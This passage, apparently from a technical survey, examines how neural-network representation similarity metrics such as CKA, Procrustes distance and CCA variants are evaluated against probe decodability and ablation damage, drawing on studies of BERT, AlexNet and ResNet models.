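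The check assumes that corresponding layers of separately trained networks are similar, which is one of the things researchers wanted to use the metrics to find out. Earlier work with other methods, including SVCCA, had suggested that intermediate layers of such networks have little in common. Kornblith and colleagues took CKA's high success rate as a sign that it captures the intuition that these networks should be similar. But a low score from CCA could mean that CCA is a poor metric or that the layers differ, and it counts against CCA either way. If one network detects fur in its fourth layer and another in its sixth, a metric that correctly matched those two layers would do worse on the check.

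A metric could also pass the check for the wrong reason, by responding to a property of the activations that changes with depth but does not affect the classification, because the check does not use the networks' outputs or accuracy. It is still popular because it needs only a few trained networks. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applies it to the language model GPT-2, and *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) uses it alongside a separate test that compares distances with how much the models disagree on a task.

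### Sensitivity and specificity

Because CKA and PWCCA disagree about which layers of different networks are most alike, Ding and colleagues proposed judging metrics by two criteria also used for medical tests, sensitivity and specificity. A metric is sensitive if its score changes when the representation changes in a way that affects function. It is specific if its score stays about the same when the change does not affect function. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a metric that always returned zero distance would have perfect specificity but no sensitivity.

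They compared five measures, all expressed as distances: linear CKA, Procrustes distance, PWCCA, and two versions of CCA, one that averages the correlations and one that averages their squares. In their main results, they use PWCCA to represent the CCA family.

Most of the networks were versions of BERT, a Transformer language model that turns each sentence into activations. BERT base has 12 layers of 768 units and BERT medium has 8 layers of 512. Researchers first train BERT on large amounts of text (pretraining) and can then train it further on a particular task (fine-tuning). A number called the seed controls the randomness in each stage. Ding and colleagues used ten BERT base networks with different pretraining seeds, 100 BERT base networks with different fine-tuning seeds, and 100 BERT medium networks that combined ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. For images, they trained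 100 ResNet-14 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. These averaged 90.2 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points.

Their first check of specificity resembled layer matching. They took five pairs of pretrained BERT base networks and compared every layer of one network with every layer of both. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of two networks with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network, even the first or last. CKA did better, placing the other network's seventh layer closer than the same network's fourth or tenth. Procrustes distance fell in between and could distinguish layers that were at least four or five positions apart.

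### Deleting principal components

To check sensitivity, Ding and colleagues removed part of a representation. A layer's principal components are directions in the space of its activations. The first component is the weighted combination of units with the largest variance, the second is the combination with the largest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A layer of 768 units has 768 components, each generally a mixture of many units.

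With the activations in an $n \times p$ matrix as before, the singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ gives the components as the columns of $V$. Deleting the $k$ smallest means dropping the last $k$ columns and keeping only the coordinates along the rest:

$$\hat{X}_{-k} = X\,V_{-k}.$$

This ablates directions instead of units. Every unit stays active but loses the part of its variation that lay along the deleted directions.

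The formulas from the four-unit example carry over, with components in place of units. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$ and $r = p - k$ components remain,

$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le r}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i \le p}\lambda_i^2}}, \qquad \text{Procrustes distance} = 2 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_{i \le p}\lambda_i}}.$$

In a hypothetical layer of 768 units, the kth principal component has 1/k of the variance of the first. Deleting all but the top 23 components removes 97 per cent of the directions and 48 per cent of the variance. CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.987, while the Procrustes distance between them is 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 2.

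Ding and colleagues trained linear probes on BERT's representations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2), and recorded how the probe's accuracy fell as they deleted components. They called a deletion detectable once the distance it produced exceeded the average distance between two networks with different seeds. In the last layer, the probe began at about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The thresholds for that layer were as follows.

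| Metric | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA reached its threshold only after the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The comparison is slightly unfair to metrics that assign large distances to networks trained from different seeds, because their thresholds are harder to reach. PWCCA had this disadvantage and still reached its threshold first, which makes the poor result for CKA more convincing.

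### From thresholds to rank correlation

These two checks still depended on intuitions about which changes ought to matter. Ding and colleagues replaced them with a procedure that needs a collection of representations $S$, a distance $d$, and a function score $f$ such as the accuracy of a probe:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as seed, depth or number of deleted components.
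2. Choose as reference the representation $A$ with the highest score $f(A)$.
3. For every representation $B$ in the collection, calculate the difference in function $|f(A) - f(B)|$ and the distance $d(A,B)$.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists.

The most accurate representation served as the reference because two inaccurate networks can make quite different mistakes. If the reference were inaccurate, another network with the same accuracy might be very far from it, which would unfairly lower the correlation. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes a later benchmark, ReSi, that instead correlates similarity with differences in accuracy or output over all pairs of networks.

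Ding and colleagues did not expect correlations close to 1, because a metric has to reflect every way representations differ and $f$ measures only one. They looked for a metric with fairly high correlations across many scores. They made 30,480 comparisons in total. The table gives Spearman's coefficient, averaged over layers when they tested several separately.

| What varied | Function score | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
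|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe: question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe: film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe: film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| BERT: both seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT: both seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
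| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe: house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

PWCCA is missing for the image classifiers because their layers had more units than there were images. (For corrupted images, the paper's summary table prints 0.041 for CKA, but its appendix gives 0.057.)

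The first two rows quantify PWCCA's poor specificity. Probe accuracy on BERT depends strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed, so a metric that is highly sensitive to the seed has a lower correlation. All the correlations were much lower in the image classifiers, where CKA was slightly ahead by Spearman's coefficient and Procrustes distance by Kendall's.

For the deletion test, Ding and colleagues took the ten pretrained BERT networks and made 14 versions of each of the last five layers, ranging from the intact layer to one with a single component left. CKA had the lowest correlation, as expected from the threshold check. The metrics differed most in the final layer, where the correlations were 0.955 for PWCCA, 0.932 for Procrustes distance and 0.766 for CKA.

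This test is less demanding than it appears. Because the smallest components are always deleted first, each further deletion removes more directions and more variance, so the distance from the intact layer grows under all of these metrics. Within a single network, the metrics would therefore rank the 14 versions in nearly the same order and score almost equally well. Their scores differ because the test mixes ten networks, so each score also depends on how strongly the metric responds to deletion relative to differences between seeds. The test also never removes a large component while keeping the small ones, so it cannot show how a metric responds when the largest component does not matter.

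### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

The other tests measured whole networks' accuracy on data unlike their training data, known as accuracy under distribution shift. In one part of the HANS test, a network must recognise that a sentence does not follow from another with the same words. For example, "the lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply that the judge thanked the lawyer. The 100 fine-tuned BERT networks performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on this part of HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent.

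All three metrics correlated with these differences, although Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary sentences only. This weakens the assumption behind the first specificity check and layer matching. If the seed can affect whether a network misclassifies a misleading sentence, then a metric's sensitivity to the seed sometimes reflects a real difference in behavior.

The ranking of the metrics on HANS was less certain than it appears from the averages. Ding and colleagues resampled the networks 2,000 times to compute confidence intervals for Spearman's coefficient. By these intervals, Procrustes distance was reliably ahead of CKA only from the eighth layer up. CKA had the highest correlation of the three metrics in the sixth and seventh layers, but its correlation fell to 0.192 in the last layer, where PWCCA's was 0.574.

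The remaining tests were the hardest. On the antonym test, the average correlations were about 0.2 for every metric. On numerical reasoning, most correlations within single layers were not distinguishable from chance, even before allowing for the seeds that many of the networks shared. For the image classifiers, Ding and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. The highest correlations, for one type of noise, were 0.171 for Procrustes distance and 0.161 for CKA. For reduced contrast, both correlations were negative, so networks measured as further from the reference tended to be closer to it in accuracy. Ding and colleagues suggested that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests for any metric to track. This explanation is less persuasive for the image classifiers, whose accuracy under Gaussian noise ranged from roughly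 23 to 40 per cent.

Ding and colleagues recommended Procrustes distance for its consistency. It came first once and second five times in the six BERT tests. Its average across those tests was only slightly higher than the others, at 0.580 compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. It had no clear lead over CKA on the image classifiers.

Later results on image classifiers do not support the recommendation of Procrustes distance. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the layer and deletion tests on ResNet18 and a small vision transformer, each trained on three datasets. In the deletion test on ResNet18, Procrustes distance had the lowest Spearman correlation of the three metrics on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, for example, it scored 0.718, against 0.722 for CKA and 0.777 for PWCCA. In the layer test, its correlation was 0.992 for ResNet18 on pictures of house numbers, but not significantly different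 from zero for the vision transformer on the same pictures. The criticisms of the other two metrics were better supported. CKA usually had a lower correlation than PWCCA in the deletion test, and PWCCA had a lower correlation than CKA in every version of the layer test.

One could avoid the problem by ignoring geometry and defining the distance between two representations as their difference in probe accuracy. Ding and colleagues object that a small set of probes may miss differences that matter. The HANS result supports this objection, since networks with nearly equal accuracy on familiar sentences behaved very differently on unfamiliar ones.

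### A new probe instead of the trained network

In the deletion test, the function score came from a probe trained on what was left of the representation. The BERT networks had only been pretrained, so they contained no classifier for film reviews that the deletion could have damaged. The drop from 80 to 63 per cent therefore means that the probe could decode less from the reduced representation. BERT's later layers could not have used this representation directly, because $\hat{X}_{-k}$ has fewer columns than the next layer has inputs. The remaining coordinates would first have to be converted back into activations of the original 768 units.

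A newly trained probe can miss damage that stops the original network from working. Suppose two units of an image classifier carry identical copies of a signal that separates cats from dogs, and the later layers use only the first. Ablating the first unit leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged, because the probe can learn to use the second, but the classifier can no longer distinguish cats from dogs.

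Deleting principal components cannot silence one of two identical units and leave the other in place. All the variance of the two units lies along their sum and none along their difference, so deletion either removes both copies or changes nothing. Silencing only one copy requires ablating single units.

In the tests on HANS and on corrupted images, Ding and colleagues scored the outputs of complete, trained networks that differed only in their seeds. They deleted components only in BERT, not in the ResNets, and scored those deletions with new probes. When Balogh and Jelasity applied deletion to image classifiers, they also used new probes, although each of their networks already had a trained classifier.

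## Groups of units: what probes can read and what the network uses, 2022

A newly trained probe and an ablation in the trained network can lead to different conclusions about the same units. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to the same groups of units in four image classifiers. They started from a question that the dispute over selective units had not resolved, which was why silencing highly selective units often does little damage even though linear probes identify those units as the most informative.

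Most earlier studies silenced units one at a time or grouped them by a single property such as selectivity. Hayne and colleagues grouped units by both their selectivity for a class and their overall activity.

### Sorting the units of a layer

Their main experiments used AlexNet and 2,500 ImageNet pictures from 50 classes, among them bookcases, brain corals and juncos, which are small birds. They took each class in turn and each layer separately. For every unit they calculated $a$, its mean activation on the class, and $b$, its mean activation on a random selection of other classes. Up to a constant factor, the two properties are

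$$\text{selectivity} = a - b, \qquad \text{magnitude} = \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

On the index that Morcos and colleagues used in 2018, a unit that averages 3 on juncos and 1 on other classes scores the same as one that averages 0.3 and 0.1. Here selectivity is the difference between the two averages, so the first unit has a selectivity of 2 and the second 0.2. Selectivity is negative when a unit responds more to other classes than to the one under study.

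A unit's selectivity and magnitude are related. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a unit with a selectivity of 2 must average at least 2 on the class and have a magnitude of at least 1. Units with very low magnitude therefore cannot rank among the most selective.

Hayne and colleagues plotted the units of a layer on these two axes. They cut the plot into four strips by selectivity, with equal numbers of units in each, and then cut each strip into four by magnitude. This gave a 4 × 4 grid whose 16 cells differ in area but hold the same number of units. In one of AlexNet's 4,096-unit dense (fully connected) layers, each cell has 256 units. A unit can be in different cells for different image classes, such as juncos and bookcases.

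### Two scores for each cell

The first score is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the cell's units alone. Hayne and colleagues followed the method of Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe computes

$$f(h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where training fits the weights $W$ and the constants $b$, and the softmax turns the results into probabilities for the classes. The network itself stays unchanged.

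A probe measures how easily a linear function can extract the class, not how much information about the class is present. When Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, the error fell almost steadily from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent at the last layer they probed, even though no layer has more information about the picture than the pixels do.

For the second score, Hayne and colleagues set all the units in the cell to zero and ran the rest of the trained network as usual. They measured the damage by the rank of the correct class. An ImageNet classifier gives a probability to each of 1,000 classes, and the correct class has rank 1 if its probability is the highest. The rank deficit is the average number of places by which the correct class falls,

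$$\text{rank deficit} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{\text{ablated}} - r_i^{\text{intact}}\right),$$

where the sum covers the $n$ pictures of the class under study and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class on picture $i$.

Suppose the intact network ranks "bookcase" 1st, 1st and 3rd for three pictures of bookcases. After one cell is ablated, the ranks are 1, 5 and 12. The label has fallen by 0, 4 and 9 places, so the rank deficit, which is the average fall, is 4.3. Ablating another cell instead gives ranks of 2, 2 and 4, and a rank deficit of 1.

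Hayne and colleagues call the rank deficit a direct measure of the impact on performance, because the rank of the correct class determines whether a picture counts as correct. That is true for each picture, but the average over pictures can order ablations differently from accuracy. In the example, the intact network classifies two of the three pictures correctly. It gets one right after the first ablation and none after the second, although the second has the smaller rank deficit. A few pictures with very large falls in rank can also dominate the average.

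### Where probes succeed and where damage occurs

With 50 classes, seven layers and 16 cells, AlexNet alone provides 5,600 pairs of scores. Probes were most accurate at both ends of the selectivity axis, where units strongly preferred either the class under study or the other classes. A probe can use units that prefer the other classes by giving them negative weights. If a unit is active for most pictures but not for juncos, for example, its low activity then counts as evidence of a junco.

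Ablation caused damage mainly in one corner of the grid, where the units were both the most selective for the class and the most active. Silencing the cell in that corner usually lowered the rank of the correct class far more than silencing any neighbouring cell. Hayne and colleagues describe the relationship more as a jump than as a gradual increase.

The damage varied greatly between classes. For bookcases, ablating the most selective and active cell in the third convolutional layer gave a rank deficit of nearly 300. Randomly ordering the 1,000 classes would give an average deficit of about 500 for a class that started at rank 1, so the network had lost much of its ability to recognise bookcases. For juncos, the rank deficit did not exceed 60 in any layer, and the most damaging cell was in the second dense layer.

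At one point the paper states that deleting the units with high probe scores has no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. This is too strong, because the cell whose deletion does the most damage is among the highly selective ones. The paper's discussion more accurately attributes the damage to a small subset of the selective units.

The arithmetic of ablation explains part of the difference between the two scores. Setting a unit to zero changes the input to the next layer by the unit's activation times its outgoing weight. A probe can compensate for a small activation by learning a large weight, but the trained network's weights are fixed. In the invented example below, each unit's activation hardly varies within either group of pictures, and the network multiplies the three units' activations by the weights shown and adds the results to its junco score.

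| Unit | Activation on juncos | Activation on other classes | Weight in junco score | Loss of junco score on junco pictures after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | +1 | 0.2 |
| B | 6 | 4 | +1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

A probe could separate juncos from everything else with any one of these units. Silencing B lowers the junco score by 6 points, while silencing A barely changes it. Silencing C has no effect on junco pictures, because its activation there was already zero, but it raises the junco score of every other picture by 3, so the network may start to label other birds as juncos. The rank deficit for juncos would not reflect this, because it counts only pictures of juncos. Silencing units selective against a class may therefore seem harmless partly because of the choice of pictures.

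The evidence for a weak relationship between probe accuracy and damage consists of colour-coded grids, and Hayne and colleagues report no correlation coefficient. The bookcase and junco results leave little doubt that the two scores differ, but do not show exactly how much.

### Four networks and the limits of the grid

Hayne and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight classes on three other ImageNet classifiers, VGG16, ResNet101 and MobileNetV2. Ablating the cell with the most selective and active units still caused the largest rank deficit in each network, averaged over the layers. Few other cells mattered in VGG16, as in AlexNet, but more of them did in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2. In MobileNetV2, cells with highly active units were important even at lower selectivity.

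They suggest batch normalisation as a possible reason, since Zhou and colleagues had found that it spreads class information over more units. But they name MobileNetV2 and VGG16 as the networks that use it, and VGG16 is one of the two with the most concentrated damage. The original 2014 VGG16 had no batch normalisation, whereas ResNet101 does, so the suggestion may fit the results better than their description implies. They did not train the same network with and without batch normalisation to test it.

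The paper lists several limits. The number of cells was chosen by hand, and the experiments covered selectivity only for classes, although selectivity for simpler features such as edges may have a different role. The experiments did not try other measures of importance, such as mutual information. They measured damage only at the output and did not follow the effects of an ablation through the layers in between.

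Comparisons between layers are also limited because larger layers have larger cells, although cells within a layer have equal numbers of units. AlexNet's third convolutional layer has 384 channels on a 13 × 13 grid, or 64,896 positions. If each position counts as a unit, a cell there has 4,056 units, about 16 times as many as in a dense layer. The high rank deficit for bookcases could be partly due to the number of units ablated.

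Probes are also less trustworthy on large cells. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many inputs can memorise its training pictures, and recommend reducing the number of inputs in large layers. A probe with 4,056 inputs and at most 2,500 pictures runs this risk. Hayne and colleagues do not say how they split the pictures between training and testing, so small differences in probe accuracy are hard to interpret.

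### The same split in other models

Studies with other methods have found the same gap between the information a probe can decode and the information the network uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the 768 units in layers of a multilingual version of BERT by their importance for grammatical properties such as tense and number. Two of their rankings came from probes. The third used only the difference between a unit's mean activations for, say, singular and plural words. The third ranking was not the best at choosing units for a probe, but it was the best at finding units the model used, which they tested by altering the top units in each ranking. The difference in means is the absolute value of Hayne and colleagues' selectivity. It is not divided by the unit's overall activity, so it favours active units, which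 is consistent with the damage in AlexNet.

More recent work on a language model also suggests that a feature's activity helps predict whether the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of features, each a direction in the space of activations. Ablating the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe's weights changed the model's true-or-false answer on 6.1 per cent of statements. Ablating 16 features chosen by both alignment and activity changed 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 1 per cent for random features. These results come from one model and one task, and most answers stayed the same even after the more effective ablation.

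A unit's activity is still only half of its effect on the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributes to the score of the winning class. In its simplest form, the contribution of unit $j$ is

$$c_j = h_j \,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j},$$

its activation times the rate at which the output score $y$ changes with that activation. A highly active unit can have a contribution near zero, or a negative one if it lowers the score. Melander and colleagues ablated groups of channels that tended to contribute together, and compared them with groups that tended to be active together. They needed fewer channels to remove a class when they chose by contribution. For the "black widow" class, removing 2 per cent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy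 on that class and left the others largely intact.

Probes can also perform poorly on activations that the network depends on. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. The transformer keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image, and an extra token from which it takes its answer. In the middle layers, probes on the patches with shapes recovered the count poorly, but replacing one of these tokens with the matching token from a picture with two shapes could change the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes on the same patches were over 90 per cent accurate, but replacing the tokens made no difference. At the very end of the network this follows from the design, since the answer depends only on the extra token. The middle-layer result is more informative, because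 a researcher with only the probe results would have judged those tokens unimportant.

### Two yardsticks for a similarity metric

A similarity metric can therefore be good at tracking what probes can decode but bad at tracking what the network uses. The invented example below shows this for four ablated cells, with distance measured between the layer before and after ablation.

| Silenced cell | Distance | Probe accuracy on the cell (%) | Rank deficit |
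|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for the class, very active | 0.20 | 90 | 120 |
| Selective for the class, less active | 0.15 | 85 | 3 |
| Selective against the class | 0.30 | 92 | 0 |
| Unselective, very active | 0.05 | 60 | 8 |

The distance puts the four cells in the same order as probe accuracy, so their Spearman correlation is 1, but its correlation with the rank deficit is −0.4. A researcher would therefore recommend this metric based on the probe results alone but reject it based on the ablation results alone. The deletion test that Ding and colleagues ran on BERT used new probes, so it tests only decodability. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, later tested real metrics against both probe and ablation results.

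The metrics can also be expected to have trouble with the second yardstick, because damage in AlexNet depended on mean activation, which researchers usually subtract from every unit before they compute a metric. If a unit has an activation of 5 on every picture, its column contains only zeros after centring, whether or not the unit has been silenced, so CKA, Procrustes distance and mean CCA don't change. In the trained network, however, silencing the unit changes the input to every unit it feeds by five times the connecting weight. A linear probe trained afterwards would lose no accuracy, because it could adjust its constants to make up for the missing 5.

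## Do the metrics follow the damage? The ablation test of 2022 to 2024

In 2021, Ding and colleagues deleted parts of a representation and measured the effect with newly trained probes. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne and colleagues (2024) instead ablated groups of units and compared each similarity metric with the resulting changes in linear decodability and in the trained network's own performance. They argued that a metric could capture all the information in a representation and still have little to do with the information the downstream network uses. They had first submitted the work in 2022, under another title, to the ICLR 2023 machine learning conference.

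### The steps of the test

The general form of the test uses one layer of a trained classifier and a fixed set of images. Let $X$ be the layer's representation of those images before any units are ablated.

1. Choose a group of units $g$ and set their activations to zero, which gives the ablated representation $Y_g$.
2. Calculate the distance $d_g$ between $X$ and $Y_g$. For a similarity score such as CKA, use one minus the score.
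3. Run the downstream network on $Y_g$ and record how far its accuracy $A$ falls.
4. Train a linear probe on $X$ and another on $Y_g$, and record how far the probe's accuracy $B$ falls.
5. Repeat this for many groups, then calculate the rank correlation between the distances and each kind of loss:

$$r_{\text{network}} = \rho_s\big(d_g,\; A(X) - A(Y_g)\big), \qquad r_{\text{probe}} = \rho_s\big(d_g,\; B(X) - B(Y_g)\big).$$

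A metric with a high $r_{\text{probe}}$ and a low $r_{\text{network}}$ tracks the information available in the layer but not the information the network uses.

The two representations in each comparison come from the same network, which avoids an ambiguity in other functional tests. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) point out in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity metrics, that when two separately trained networks make different predictions, the cause may lie in their representations or in the classifiers applied to them. In an ablation test the downstream weights stay fixed, so any change in predictions must come from the altered representation.

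The probe in step 4 has to be retrained on $Y_g$. A probe trained on $X$ and applied to $Y_g$ would act like a small downstream network with fixed weights, and its drop in accuracy would measure how much that particular probe relied on the silenced units. In the last layer before the output, the network's own classifier is usually linear too, so the two outcomes there differ only in whether the weights can adapt to the ablation. In earlier layers they also differ because the downstream network can compute things that a linear probe can't.

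The groups should have the same number of units. If one group has 10 units, another 50 and another 250, the distance and both losses will probably all increase with group size. Even a count of the silenced units would then correlate well with the damage, and a useful metric has to do better than that.

Normalisation also matters. Suppose a layer consists of two identical units, each with a variance of 1. If one is silenced, the best rotation puts the intact layer's two copies of the signal onto a single axis, so the two representations differ only in scale. Normalising removes that difference, so Procrustes distance is zero and CKA is 1, even if the downstream network relied entirely on the silenced copy. Without normalisation, the squared Procrustes distance is $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.17. Klabunde and colleagues tested Procrustes distance with and without normalisation and found that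 the choice can change the result substantially. For one network that classifies the nodes of a graph, the correlation with differences in predictions was 0.63 with normalisation and −0.18 without.

### An example with five ablations

In the following invented example, a researcher silences five groups of 20 channels, one group at a time, and records the Procrustes distance and the two losses in percentage points. The ranks are in brackets.

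| Silenced group | Distance | Loss of probe accuracy | Loss of network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 (1) | 0.5 (1) | 0.2 (1) |
| B | 0.06 (2) | 1.0 (2) | 12.0 (4) |
| C | 0.10 (3) | 2.0 (3) | 1.0 (2) |
| D | 0.18 (4) | 9.0 (5) | 20.0 (5) |
| E | 0.35 (5) | 6.0 (4) | 4.0 (3) |

For the probe, the ranks differ by 1 for groups D and E and match for the others, so the squared differences sum to 2 and $r_{\text{probe}} = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. For the network, the differences are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 2. Their squares sum to 10, which gives $r_{\text{network}} = 1 - 60/120 = 0.5$.

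Group B accounts for much of the gap. Silencing it costs the network 12 points, although the representation barely changes and a new probe recovers almost all of that loss. Excluding group B leaves four ablations, and both correlations are then 0.8.

Five ablations are therefore too few to show that the metric correlates better with one loss than with the other. A correlation of 0.5 is not clearly different from chance. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, of which 27 give a correlation of 0.5 or more and only 5 give 0.9 or more.

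The number of ablations needed to distinguish two correlations depends on the gap between them. By the usual approximation for independent correlations, the difference between 0.9 and 0.5 becomes significant at the 5 per cent level with about 13 ablations, and the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 with about 400. These figures are rough, because both correlations use the same distances and ablations within one network are not independent.

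### Metrics for layers with more units than images

Klabunde and colleagues describe the study as extending the 2021 test to the high-dimensional representations of convolutional networks. Such layers cause two problems for similarity metrics, one of which is the amount of computation. AlexNet's third convolutional layer has 64,896 units, so a table of covariances between them has 4.2 billion entries. With 1,000 images, however, the image-by-image tables $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$ have only a million entries each.

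Linear CKA is already a comparison of these two tables. Procrustes distance can use them too, because the nuclear norm in its formula depends only on their product:

$$\|X^{\top}Y\|_* = \sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i(KL)},$$

where $\lambda_i(KL)$ are the eigenvalues of $KL$. This gives exactly the same distance as the original formula, without the large table.

The other problem affects CCA alone, which gives every full-rank representation the same score once a layer has as many units as there are images. Regularised CCA avoids this by adding a constant $\kappa$ to every unit's variance before rescaling. The squared correlations are then the eigenvalues of

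$$K(K + \kappa I)^{-1}\,L(L + \kappa I)^{-1}.$$

If $\kappa = 0$ and the tables have full rank, each factor reduces to the identity matrix and every correlation is 1. The correlations depend on the data when $\kappa$ is above zero.

They also depend on the size of $\kappa$. In the layer with four uncorrelated units of variance 8, 4, 2 and 1, a surviving unit of variance $\lambda$ contributes $\lambda/(\lambda + \kappa)$ to the total, and a silenced unit contributes nothing. For each unit, the table shows the share of the score lost when that unit is silenced.

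| Unit silenced | $\kappa = 0$ | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| variance 8 | 25% | 31% | 52% |
| variance 4 | 25% | 28% | 27% |
| variance 2 | 25% | 23% | 14% |
| variance 1 | 25% | 18% | 7% |

At $\kappa = 0$ the score ignores variance, as ordinary mean CCA does. At $\kappa = 100$ each unit counts almost exactly in proportion to its variance. "Regularised CCA" therefore covers a range of metrics, and a poor result for one value of $\kappa$ may not hold for another. The 2025 survey by Klabunde and colleagues similarly describes a metric that did about as well as CKA and Procrustes distance on the 2021 test but depended on a good choice of regularisation strength.

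### Decodability and performance

In the ICLR version, every metric predicted both kinds of change after ablation. This result is fairly weak on its own. With 5,600 ablations, the number in the group's earlier AlexNet grid, a rank correlation of 0.03 would be statistically significant if the ablations were independent. A correlation that small would account for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in the ranks.

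The main finding of Hayne and colleagues' 2024 paper is that all the metrics followed changes in decodability better than changes in network performance. Procrustes distance and CKA did better on average than the regularised versions of CCA, but their advantage was smaller when the test was network performance. The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

The main finding is plausible given the team's 2022 experiment, in which many groups of units that were informative to a probe could be silenced with little damage to the network. It also fits the mathematics of the metrics, since Harvey and colleagues show that CKA and CCA can both be interpreted as measuring agreement between optimal linear decoders. The size of the gap between the two correlations is harder to interpret, because factors unrelated to a metric can lower its correlation with network damage.

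One such reason is measurement noise. If a metric's true correlation with the damage is $r$, the observed correlation is approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{R},$$

where $R$ is the reliability of the damage scores, meaning the correlation between two independent measurements of the same losses. A researcher could estimate $R$ by splitting the test images in half and measuring each ablation's damage on both halves. Silencing a small group often changes the network's accuracy by only a few images, so $R$ may be low. If the probe losses are more reliable, every metric will seem to follow decodability better, even if its true correlation with both outcomes is the same.

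Noise would also shrink the advantage of the better metrics. If the true correlations with network damage are 0.8 for Procrustes distance and 0.5 for regularised CCA, a reliability of 0.36 reduces the observed correlations to 0.48 and 0.30, and the lead falls from 0.30 to 0.18. Noise could therefore explain both the lower correlations with performance and the smaller lead of Procrustes and CKA, so these shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence against the metrics. If the lead shrank by a larger factor than the correlations, noise alone could not explain the results.

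Concentrated damage can make a metric look almost useless on any test that uses rank correlation, even if the metric identifies the only units that matter. Suppose that a layer has 16 groups of units and that silencing one disables the network, while silencing any other does no harm. Even if a metric gives the harmful group the largest distance, its Spearman correlation with the damage is only 0.42, because the 15 harmless groups tie for damage while their distances differ. If silencing those 15 groups instead causes tiny losses in random order, the correlation averages 0.18. Damage in the 2022 grids was similarly concentrated. A researcher can check for this problem by also reporting how often the metric ranks the most harmful group first.

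Neither effect makes the main finding wrong, because the 2022 experiment found a gap between probes and damage without using any similarity metric. But the size of the performance shortfall depends on how reliable and how evenly spread the two kinds of loss were.

The ranking of the metrics agrees only partly with earlier work. In the 2021 deletion test on BERT, Ding and colleagues found that CKA performed worse than both Procrustes distance and PWCCA, but in the ablation test it performed better than the CCA-based methods. The choice of what to remove may explain much of this difference. The 2021 test deleted low-variance directions first, while a group of silenced units can include high-variance units, to which CKA responds strongly. The two tests also used different networks and different versions of CCA.

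Procrustes distance did well in both tests, which is some evidence for it, but Balogh and Jelasity ranked it below CKA and PWCCA when they repeated the deletion test on ResNet18. Its lead is also only an average, so regularised CCA could still be the better choice for some networks or layers.

### Choosing metrics by ablation

Hayne and colleagues conclude that interpretability methods will be more effective if they rely on similarity metrics evaluated with ablation tests. This claim goes further than their experiment, which measured how well the metrics follow two kinds of loss. To test the claim, researchers would need to use metrics that did well under ablation and metrics that did badly for the same task, such as finding the layers where two networks process images differently, and check the answers independently.

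If Procrustes distance and CKA track network performance only slightly better than the other metrics do, an ablation test gives a weaker reason to prefer them than a probe test does. The ablation test may be more useful as a warning about all the metrics, since even the best of them tracks decodability more closely than network performance.

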